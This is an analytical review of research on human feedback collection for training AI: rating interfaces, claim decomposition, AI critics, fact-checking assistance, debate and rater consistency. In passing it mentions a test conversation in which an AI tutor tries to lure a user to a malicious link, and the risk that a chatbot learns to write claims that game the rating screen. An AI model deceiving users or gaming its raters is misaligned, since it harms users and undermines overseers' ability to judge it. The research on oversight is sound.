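*FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) began with a study of how people use an ordinary comparison screen. Twelve people compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up one of six cans and puts it in a bin. Afterward, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been thinking. Many hadn't known at first what to look for. One person treated knocking over a can as a serious fault, but changed his priorities partway through after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can without trouble. Another missed a small collision between a can and the table, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious".

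The FARPLS system has a feature for each of these problems. To help people settle on criteria, it starts with pairs of videos that differ widely, so that people see the range of behaviour before judging close cases. To reveal details, it adds buttons that replay moments such as a collision, the pick-up or the can's highest point.

The screen also charts things that are hard or impossible to see in a video, such as power use and contact force. The software measures 11 kinds of feature and picks the value that is most unusual for each video:

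z = (x − average) / standard deviation

Suppose the arm's path is 2.6 metres long, the average is 2.0 metres and the standard deviation is 0.2 metres. The path length then has a z-score of 3. If no other feature is further from its average, measured in standard deviations, the chart shows path length, with the other video's value beside it.

To keep people attentive, the software repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs and then after every ten. If a person gives the same answer as before, a message praises their care. Otherwise, the message suggests a break and asks them to stay attentive.

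Lyu and colleagues tested FARPLS with 42 people. Half used it, and half used a plain screen with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| Average per person | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
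| Confidence in own labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. People with the plain screen were fairly confident even though they contradicted themselves on about two in ten repeated comparisons, so asking raters how sure they are would not have exposed the problem. In interviews, 18 of these 21 people said they had overlooked power use, and 14 said the same of contact force.

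The cause of the gain in consistency is harder to identify. The FARPLS group had new charts, new buttons, a different order of pairs and messages about their consistency, and the study didn't test these separately. People may have taken more care simply because they could see from the messages that someone was checking.

The order of pairs may also have made the repeats easier. The software drew each repeat at random from the pairs a person had already judged, so about a third of the repeats came from the first 15 pairs. FARPLS put contrasting pairs early, and a person is more likely to judge a contrasting pair the same way twice.

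Greater consistency doesn't show that the labels were more valid, either. The chart for a given video stays the same, so a rater who follows it will tend to repeat the same answer whether or not the highlighted feature matters. For example, an unusual path length may be irrelevant to someone who wants the cans to arrive undamaged. Training robots on both sets of labels would be a better test, but Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to do this.

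### Comparing groups of behaviours

FARPLS made each judgment slower. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each judgment by having people compare groups of clips.

The software first measures how similar the recorded movements are, stretching or compressing them in time so that a slow hop can match a fast one. It then arranges the clips in a circular chart. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and segments further out stand for larger and larger groups of similar clips. Clicking an outer segment selects the whole group.

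The user picks two groups of clips, watches them side by side and says which group is better. Coloured lines across the chart show which clips the user has already compared. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, where three reward models' predictions differ. The researchers left the predicted rewards off the chart to avoid influencing the user.

A reward model learns from pairs of clips, so the software has to convert each group judgment into pairwise labels. Suppose a user prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five. Pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would give 40 labels. The software instead samples eight pairs, the number of clips in the larger group, and makes sure that every clip appears at least once. In each pair, it labels the clip from the preferred group as the better one.

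When the researchers used all the pairs, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. Forty labels from one decision mostly repeat the same information, like the overlapping pairs that caused problems for InstructGPT. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because a weak clip in the better group can be worse than a strong clip in the other. Users can reduce these errors by removing stray clips or moving them to the other group before they answer.

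In a simulation with six tasks, agents earned 69% more reward, on a normalised scale, when they were trained by a program that explored the chart and compared groups than by one that compared pairs. But the exploring program chose its groups by their true rewards, which no real user could see. When both programs produced the same number of training labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.078). With labels equalised, a third program, which compared only the groups an algorithm suggested, did significantly worse than the one that compared pairs. So the benefit of groups seems to come partly from producing more labels per decision and partly from letting someone choose informative comparisons.

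Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning then tried both methods. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each tool. Group comparison produced 86.7% more training labels than pairwise comparison, and 10.8% of its labels contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The final robots trained with groups earned an average of 1,043 points, compared with 648 for pairs, and were better in seven of the ten sessions.

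If the two tools were equally good, groups would still win at least seven sessions out of ten about 17% of the time. The researchers say they cannot claim statistical significance. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's news item, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, makes a less careful headline claim of a 60% improvement to a popular method for fine-tuning AI models. That figure matches the gap between 648 and 1,043 points for this one simulated robot.

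The lower error rate also calls for caution, because users chose about a third of their group comparisons themselves and could pick easy ones, while the pairwise tool showed them the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most.

The participants rated the group tool as more efficient but harder to use. Even the person who trained the best robot said that comparing pairs was less demanding. A careless answer can also spoil eight labels instead of one. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the method for trained, attentive users and for rounds with fewer than 200 clips. Under those conditions it can be quick. The researchers taught the same robot a double backflip in 34 minutes with 1,032 labels, while Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 separate comparisons for a single backflip.

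### Splitting long answers into claims

People can recognise a group of similar robot hops at a glance, but they have to read text one sentence at a time. A rater comparing two long answers must remember the first while reading the second, and look back to check what each said about the same point.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the decomposition principle, which holds that people often judge more accurately when they break a hard judgment into easier ones. J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues studied this principle in 1975. For example, someone estimating how much coffee a town drinks can estimate the population, the share who drink coffee and the cups each drinker has per day, then multiply. Arithmetic combines those estimates, but a rater using DxHF still has to weigh the parts after reading them and choose an answer.

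The software prepares the screen in three steps. First, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, breaks every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. One sentence, for example, covers a man's acting roles, the two short films he wrote and directed, and the first feature he is developing. The model splits it into four claims, one each for the acting, the writing, the directing and the feature. The instructions are meant to keep the model to words from the original text, but it sometimes adds or changes a few.

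Next, a smaller language model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question from 0 to 1, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Finally, the software links claims with similar meanings across the two answers, and GPT-4o writes a keyword for each link.

Raters start with the ordinary screen and can press a "decompose" button to break the answers into claims. The original answers then move to the sides, with the two lists of claims between them. Pointing at a claim highlights any matching claim in the other answer, and pointing at a keyword also highlights the original passages.

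### One pair of answers on both screens

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a rater compares two answers of six or seven sentences each. Answer A says to blot the stain, soak the jumper in cold water with wool detergent and dry it flat. It also mentions that the colour comes from grape skins. Answer B opens with sympathy, says to blot the stain and rinse it in very hot water, and ends with advice on protecting clothes at parties.

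On the ordinary screen, the rater reads all of A and then all of B. Both recommend blotting and then using water, so their advice seems similar. The rater has to notice "very hot" in the middle of B, remember or look up what A said about temperature, and realise that hot water can shrink wool. A rater in a hurry may choose B because it sounds kinder.

After pressing "decompose", the rater sees "Soak the jumper in cold water" in one list and "Rinse the stain in very hot water" in the other, joined by a keyword such as "water". The remark about grape skins and the advice about parties are pale grey. The contradiction is now easy to find, although the rater still needs to know that hot water damages wool. The software doesn't check facts or recommend an answer, unlike AI assistants that show raters a verdict.

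The screen may also fade the sympathetic opening, since it has little to do with removing wine. If kindness matters to the person who asked, this hides part of what makes B good.

### Testing DxHF

Shi and colleagues first tested splitting answers into claims with simulated raters on 50 pairs of answers. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of each whole answer or each claim, and a Boltzmann-rational program chose between the totals with varying amounts of randomness. Splitting the answers, dropping irrelevant claims and giving linked claims extra weight produced the most accurate choices at every level of randomness. Splitting helped most clearly when the simulated raters were very unreliable.

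Part of that advantage may come from how the scores are combined. The paper describes a claim-based score as an average, but its printed formula adds the claims' scores without dividing by their number. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 as a whole and the other 0.7. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each answer instead has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the rater picks the better one 73% of the time. It appears more accurate only because the numbers are bigger. Adding scores also favours answers with more claims.

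The study with people avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, and each judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary screen. They used pairs of answers similar in length, each with at least five sentences, and left out questions that required specialist knowledge. They counted a judgment as accurate if it matched the label in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences.

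| | Ordinary screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments matching the dataset | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per judgment | – | 18 seconds longer |

The difference of 4.7 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.029). It amounts to about one extra match per 21 judgments, so each extra match takes more than six minutes of additional rater time. A developer could use that time to get second opinions instead, but the study didn't compare the two.

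When the researchers left out people who gave the highest certainty rating, the gain rose to 6.4 points (p = 0.006). This fits the idea that splitting helps most when people are unsure, but the remaining group included 138 of the 160 participants, so "unsure" here means anything short of complete certainty. The paper is unclear about whether the filter removed people or only their most certain answers. If it removed people, the other 22 must have done about six points worse with DxHF on average, which could easily be chance in such a small group.

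The study also used only ten pairs. A large number of participants makes it less likely that a few unusual people explain the result, but it provides little evidence that the result holds for other questions and answers. An improvement of 47 points on one pair and none on the other nine would produce the same average.

In a smaller study, 36 people each judged three pairs with the full version, three without the links and three without the fading.

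| Version | Usefulness (1–5) | Judgments matching the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% |
| Without fading | 3.81 | about 63% |

The version significantly affected how useful people found the tool, but accuracy barely differed. Each version received 108 judgments, so the percentages correspond to 72, 71 and 68 matches. All three versions split the answers into claims, so this study can't show how much the splitting itself helped.

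In their comments, many participants said they liked the tool for complicated answers but preferred the ordinary screen for simple ones, where the extra information distracted them. A "decompose" button suits these preferences, provided that raters can tell which answers need decomposing.

### What counts as accurate

A score of 66.3% looks poor if the dataset's labels are always right. Each label records one worker's choice, though Shi and colleagues describe the labels as the result of popular votes. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of how it collected the data, workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn.

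Anthropic's researchers agreed with those workers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons. The company told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts thoroughly. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) also gives examples of four types of noisy data in the dataset.

Other projects also suggest that a perfect score is out of reach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same answer 68% of the time. These figures come from different material, so they don't set an exact ceiling for DxHF, but they suggest that 66.3% may be close to the best that careful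 raters could achieve against such labels.

A better judgment can even count as inaccurate under this measure. If the original worker preferred the answer with the hot water because it sounded kinder, a DxHF user who notices the mistake and picks the other answer is marked inaccurate. The experiment shows only that DxHF brought people's choices closer to those of earlier raters, who had read ordinary paragraphs. That could be because people read more carefully, or because the display drew them towards the same prominent points.

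A stronger test would use pairs with a known difference. Researchers could copy an answer, change one fact or instruction, and measure how often raters using each screen choose the correct version. For differences without a factual answer, they could compare raters' choices with those of experts given plenty of time to read both texts.

### What splitting loses, and how it can steer

Besides its claims, an answer has a tone, an order and links between its parts. Shi and colleagues designed DxHF for judging helpfulness in factual or practical tasks, and they consider it poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that a rater who reads only the claims may never form an overall impression of the answer.

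In an example from the instructions for GPT-4o, a sentence that begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention" becomes the claim "driver needs to be paying attention", which no longer shows that this is a conclusion from something earlier. A rater looking at the list could miss that the conclusion doesn't follow. The same example turns one remark about the driver having "his or her own ideas" into two almost identical claims, which makes a single point look like two.

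Conditions are just as easily lost. If an answer says "If the label allows it, wash the jumper by machine", a list of claims might drop the condition or separate it from the advice, which would make sensible advice look reckless. Raters can catch such errors by reading the original text, which stays on the screen, but the more of it they read, the less time the list saves.

The choice of shade can also influence a rater's judgment. The software fades claims that seem unrelated to the question, but some of those claims may be important. For example, if the question is about wine stains, the software could fade a warning never to mix two cleaning products. A rater who trusts the shading would then skip what might be the most important sentence in the answer.

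Shi and colleagues recognise that the language model may introduce its own bias. They reduce the risk by keeping claims close to the original wording, showing them in their original order by default and leaving the full answers visible. They didn't measure how much the shading influences raters' choices. Giving some raters the same claims with random shading would show whether their preferences follow the darker text.

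Training could increase any such bias, because a chatbot can easily write more of the short, relevant-looking claims that stand out on the screen. Shi suggests future screens could use language models to summarise long outputs and point out possible problems. That would save more reading but also give those models more control over what the rater notices.

Raters can also pick out the important passages themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they highlight what they like and dislike in both answers, give reasons, and then choose one. This makes them look at the details before they judge the answers overall, and no AI directs their attention. But they can only highlight what they notice, so a rater who misses the hot water on the ordinary screen will probably miss it here too.

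### Ordinary design faults

Raters can have trouble even with a screen that has no charts or AI-generated claims. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS evaluate texts from four language models, then interviewed them. Each person used one of four rating methods, with five people per method.

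Most participants had difficulty finding the instructions or the definitions of terms. To see a definition, they had to hold the mouse over a small information icon and wait, and many moved on before it appeared. Others clicked the icon, which sent them back to the top of the page. Without the definition, people have to guess what a criterion means, and if they guess differently, their answers aren't comparable.

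In two of the methods, the layout also made people keep scrolling between the text and the questions about it. All five people who scored single texts one question at a time complained about this.

The researchers redesigned that version by adding an introductory page, turning the definitions into links that open with a click, putting all the questions in one table and keeping the text in view as people scrolled. Five new people then tried it. Nobody complained about the text's visibility or readability, but two still had trouble finding the definitions.

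The new version took 16 minutes longer on average, even though its pages were about half as long. Much of the extra time went into written comments, which rose from an average of 52 words to 177 after the researchers asked more specifically for people's reasons. People also chose the middle of the five-point scale 33 times, compared with 59 in the old version. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the redesign made people think more carefully. But the redesign also replaced separate answer labels for each question with a single scale of agreement, which alone could have changed the ratings.

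The evidence for better agreement is weak. Measured agreement rose from 0.965 to 0.975, a small change between two groups of five people. The paper gives both figures the same confidence interval, −0.18 to 0.26, which must be wrong because it contains neither figure.

Five people are too few to measure rating quality, but they can be enough to show that an icon doesn't work or that everyone is scrolling. Watching a few raters use the screen costs little, and a developer can do it before paying hundreds of people to give feedback through a faulty page.

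## Giving raters help from an AI

DxHF rearranges two answers, but the rater still has to know the relevant facts, such as that hot water shrinks wool. An AI assistant can look for mistakes in the answers, which helps when the rater lacks the time or knowledge to find them. However, the rater may also accept the assistant's own mistakes.

### CriticGPT

To help raters review computer code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in ChatGPT's programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors supplied most of the training examples by inserting subtle bugs into working answers and describing them. Other contractors then reviewed code with CriticGPT's comments already on the screen, and could keep, edit or delete them.

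Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who didn't, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. But their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its comment agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without CriticGPT, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some contractors may have accepted a criticism too readily. The team didn't test whether the improved reviews led to a better chatbot.

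In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and say that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. They chose to let the newer reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure doesn't count the bugs programmers overlook because the reviewer found nothing, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

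### Nine kinds of help with fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of presenting an assistant's work (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer. People recruited through Prolific, who had no special skill in fact-checking, then judged the sentences and could search the web.

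The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the most common verdict as the final one, and the share of remaining runs that produced it as the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

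The assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%. The main experiment concerns these 280 sentences, where human judgment is most useful.

Ten separate groups of about 70 people each took part. One worked without help, another saw only search results, and a third also saw the quotes the assistant had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw a "debate" of two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading.

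| Help on the screen | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

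The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the breakdown.

Selected quotes were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This is modest evidence, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and one such result could easily arise by chance. Overall accuracy with the quotes also did not differ significantly from overall accuracy with the display that added reasoning and verdicts. The clearest differences appear only when the sentences the AI judged correctly are analyzed separately from those it got wrong.

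### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Raters over-rely on an assistant when they accept its wrong verdict but would have judged correctly without help, and under-rely when they stay wrong although the assistant is right. Jain and colleagues could not compare the same person's judgments of a sentence with and without help, so they measured over-reliance as a fall in a group's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong.

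Showing reasoning and a verdict together caused a large fall, with or without a confidence score (p < 0.001). Showing a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning caused a smaller fall (p = 0.042). The confidence scores on these sentences were never above 62%, so people over-relied on the assistant even when the screen showed a high chance of error. The falls were not significant when people saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict.

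Extra pay did not solve the problem. In a follow-up, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate by getting at least 80% of their judgments right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong.

Showing raters either a debate or only search results avoided over-reliance, but neither helped when the AI was right. People given only search results spent the longest on each sentence, so they probably read at least some of the results. The debate contained twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides.

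A weakness of the measure is that it counts the assistant as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found the right web page and misread it. In that case, someone who sees only the quote can still reach the correct answer, which may be why quotes did no harm when the AI was wrong.

### How a better average can hide worse checking

Suppose a developer uses the display with reasoning and verdicts for 1,000 sentences, and the AI is right about 900 of them. The table applies the accuracy rates from Jain and colleagues' experiment, but those rates may differ on easier sentences.

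| Correct human judgments | Without help | With reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| On the 900 sentences the AI judged correctly | 642 | 774 |
| On the 100 sentences the AI judged wrongly | 62 | 45 |
| Total | 704 | 819 |

The display raises average accuracy from about 70% to 82%, but people now correct 45 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 62. The AI alone would have judged the other 900 sentences correctly, so the developer gains nothing from human judgments on those. The developer employs people to catch the AI's errors, but if he looked only at average accuracy, he would adopt a display that makes them worse at catching those errors.

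At these rates, the average rises whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. A better assistant makes the problem harder to see, because its errors make up a smaller share of the total. If the assistant tends to approve one kind of false statement and raters follow it, the raters share a bias that more data won't remove.

AI advice can help raters even when they rely on it too much. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against defendants who fail to respond, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. They gained more from correct advice than they lost by accepting wrong advice, though they still over-relied on the AI somewhat across the legal requirements they checked. Reporting the gains and losses separately lets a court decide whether it can tolerate the remaining errors.

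### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues also tried assigning each sentence to either the AI or human raters, depending on which was more likely to be right. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and a majority vote of unaided raters otherwise. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The whole gain comes from the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This adds about 30 correct judgments, or 1.6% of all 1,918. The method depends on the AI's confidence score being lower when it is likely to be wrong, and on people not finding the same sentences as hard as the AI does. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off and measured the gain on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

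In a later round, raters saw the selected quotes, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. The difference from 89.3% was statistically significant, but practice may explain part of it because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

A further round gives a fairer comparison because practised raters worked with and without help over the same period. Combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 74.1% of the time without help but only 70.0% when they saw the assistant's full output, including its confidence. The same help had made no significant difference to beginners' overall accuracy. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could therefore keep using it long after it has stopped helping. Having some raters continue to work without help would reveal the change.

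### Two answers, or many small questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project that Jain directed, tested these ideas on a wider range of questions. The 1,886 items included web searches, long stories, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people answered without assistance from the study.

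Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence barely helped. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect assignment could have added at most 8.9 points. The confidence scores were also a poor guide, and on the deception conversations they were no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

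The researchers then tried two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the second, GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered them. It passed the smaller questions where its confidence was below 0.8 to a person, then combined all the answers into a final one.

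| Accuracy | 46 questions the AI got right | 76 questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right (p = 0.006). The 5.3-point increase on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

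Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, noting that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But by Jain and colleagues' measure there was no over-reliance, because people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong did not fall. Unaided people got fewer than one in five of those questions right, so most of those who took a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway. The second answer was also sometimes correct when the first was not. Even the difference between the two gains is uncertain, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p = 0.09.

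Whether suggestions helped depended on the question. A suggested answer gave people something specific to look for in a long story, but it also gave them an excuse to stop working on tedious puzzles. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which a developer could check by shuffling the order.

Smaller questions made no significant difference in either column. They seemed to help with chains of facts that people could look up one at a time, but they failed on all 17 conversations that tested for deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about things like weeds and keeping cats away, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who received them couldn't give the judgment the researchers wanted.

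These results are hard to interpret as human judgments because GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer and, on the long stories, passed almost no questions to people. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people saw the AI's proposed answers to the smaller questions, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them prevents over-reliance. The unaided group is an imperfect baseline because its members could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.

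### Debate with a stronger model

Debate did better in a newer experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known topics in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side made three arguments of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

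Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was only modestly above 50%. When other people read a debate and then answered a question on a related point, they scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. The results support debate as a way to correct false beliefs, but they don't show that it makes people accurate judges.

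Carro and colleagues' results are also compatible with Jain and colleagues' weaker result, because the studies differed in design. Carro and colleagues gave people short arguments that answered each other over three rounds, while Jain and colleagues gave them two long, separate reports. Jain and colleagues also compared reading the debate with searching the web for oneself, whereas Carro and colleagues compared each person's answer with their first guess.

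### Evidence without a verdict

The argument for showing raters only evidence is that the AI does the searching but gives no verdict to accept, so raters still have to decide what a quote proves. Jain and colleagues' first comparison fits this argument, since quotes helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong.

Raters may not read the evidence. In earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside pages, people clicked only about 10–28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people opened documents much more often when they were part of the screen. In that study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on eight claims, each with two documents that opened with a click, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim.

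Written explanations made people less likely to open every document. Among people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the source. Opening a document doesn't prove that someone read it carefully, and people still used the AI's verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Every group saw a verdict, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of showing people only the evidence.

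The wording of the question also affected what people read. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true or false, and the participants concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI's output. The researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, so they changed the answer options to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research" and added a five-minute limit. A developer who wants raters to judge the evidence could keep the original question.

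An AI assistant that gives raters quotes without a verdict still influences them, because it chooses the quotes and can leave out the one source that contradicts a claim. DxHF has a similar influence when it chooses which claims to fade. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants also trusted documents more when they contained statistics, although they couldn't see where the numbers came from. Giving raters unselected search results avoids the selection problem, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment it took the most time and brought no significant gain.

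A developer could also withhold the AI's verdict until the rater has read the quotes and recorded an answer, then let the rater revise it. Earlier research that both Jain and Warren cite found that asking people to decide first can reduce over-reliance. Recording both answers would also show how often raters corrected a mistake after seeing the verdict and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

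## Asking the same person twice

A rater who judges the same answer twice, and learns nothing new in between, should give the same judgment both times. If the judgments differ, at least one is a poor guide to what the rater wants, and a developer who collects only one judgment per item won't notice. In a position paper about this problem, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

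### Four kinds of answer

The idea comes from survey research. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. They had no settled view but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which helps explain why a person's score and choice can favor different answers.

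The paper sorts raters' answers into four categories. Each example below shows the scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot reply.

| Category | What the rater is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | Answering only because the screen asks | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed while answering | Judging by whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
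| Fault of the measuring instrument | Misreading the task or the scale | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 |

Each category calls for a different response. A developer can discard non-attitudes, ask a better question when people form preferences as they answer, repair a faulty screen, and train on genuine preferences. The third category also includes raters who interpret a criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive.

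### PRISM: accidental repeats

The examples come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models about topics they chose. Each person's opening prompt brought up to four answers, which the person rated on sliders from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. The researchers didn't plan any repeats, but sometimes the same person rated the same text more than once.

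Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of prompts from the same person that had a similarity in meaning of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's ratings of the two answers differed by 15 points or more, and 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But in 71 of the 136, the prompt or the answer wasn't word for word the same, so some of these raters may have been rating answers of different quality. Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 inconsistent pairs, with an average difference of 35 points.

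The researchers classed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed while answering, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts leave out the consistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. Largely because of that rule, they classed all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

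Some of the variation may have come from how the interface displayed the answers. People rated each answer next to others, so the same greeting could look better beside three poor replies than beside three good ones. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed two answers from the same model. If the model wrote the same thing twice, the rater scored two identical answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but one of their examples is a reply about "tips on better investing your money", scored 100 and 50. That reply is unlikely to have come up word for word in two separate conversations.

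### PluriHarms: the same request in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were deliberately borderline. Nobody saw a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of related prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For each of the other four, they decided which prompt was more harmful.

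Their headline figure is that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) differed by at least 15 points. This counts all seven pairs of prompts, including the four where the prompts actually differed. In 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as a consistent rater should according to the researchers' own analysis.

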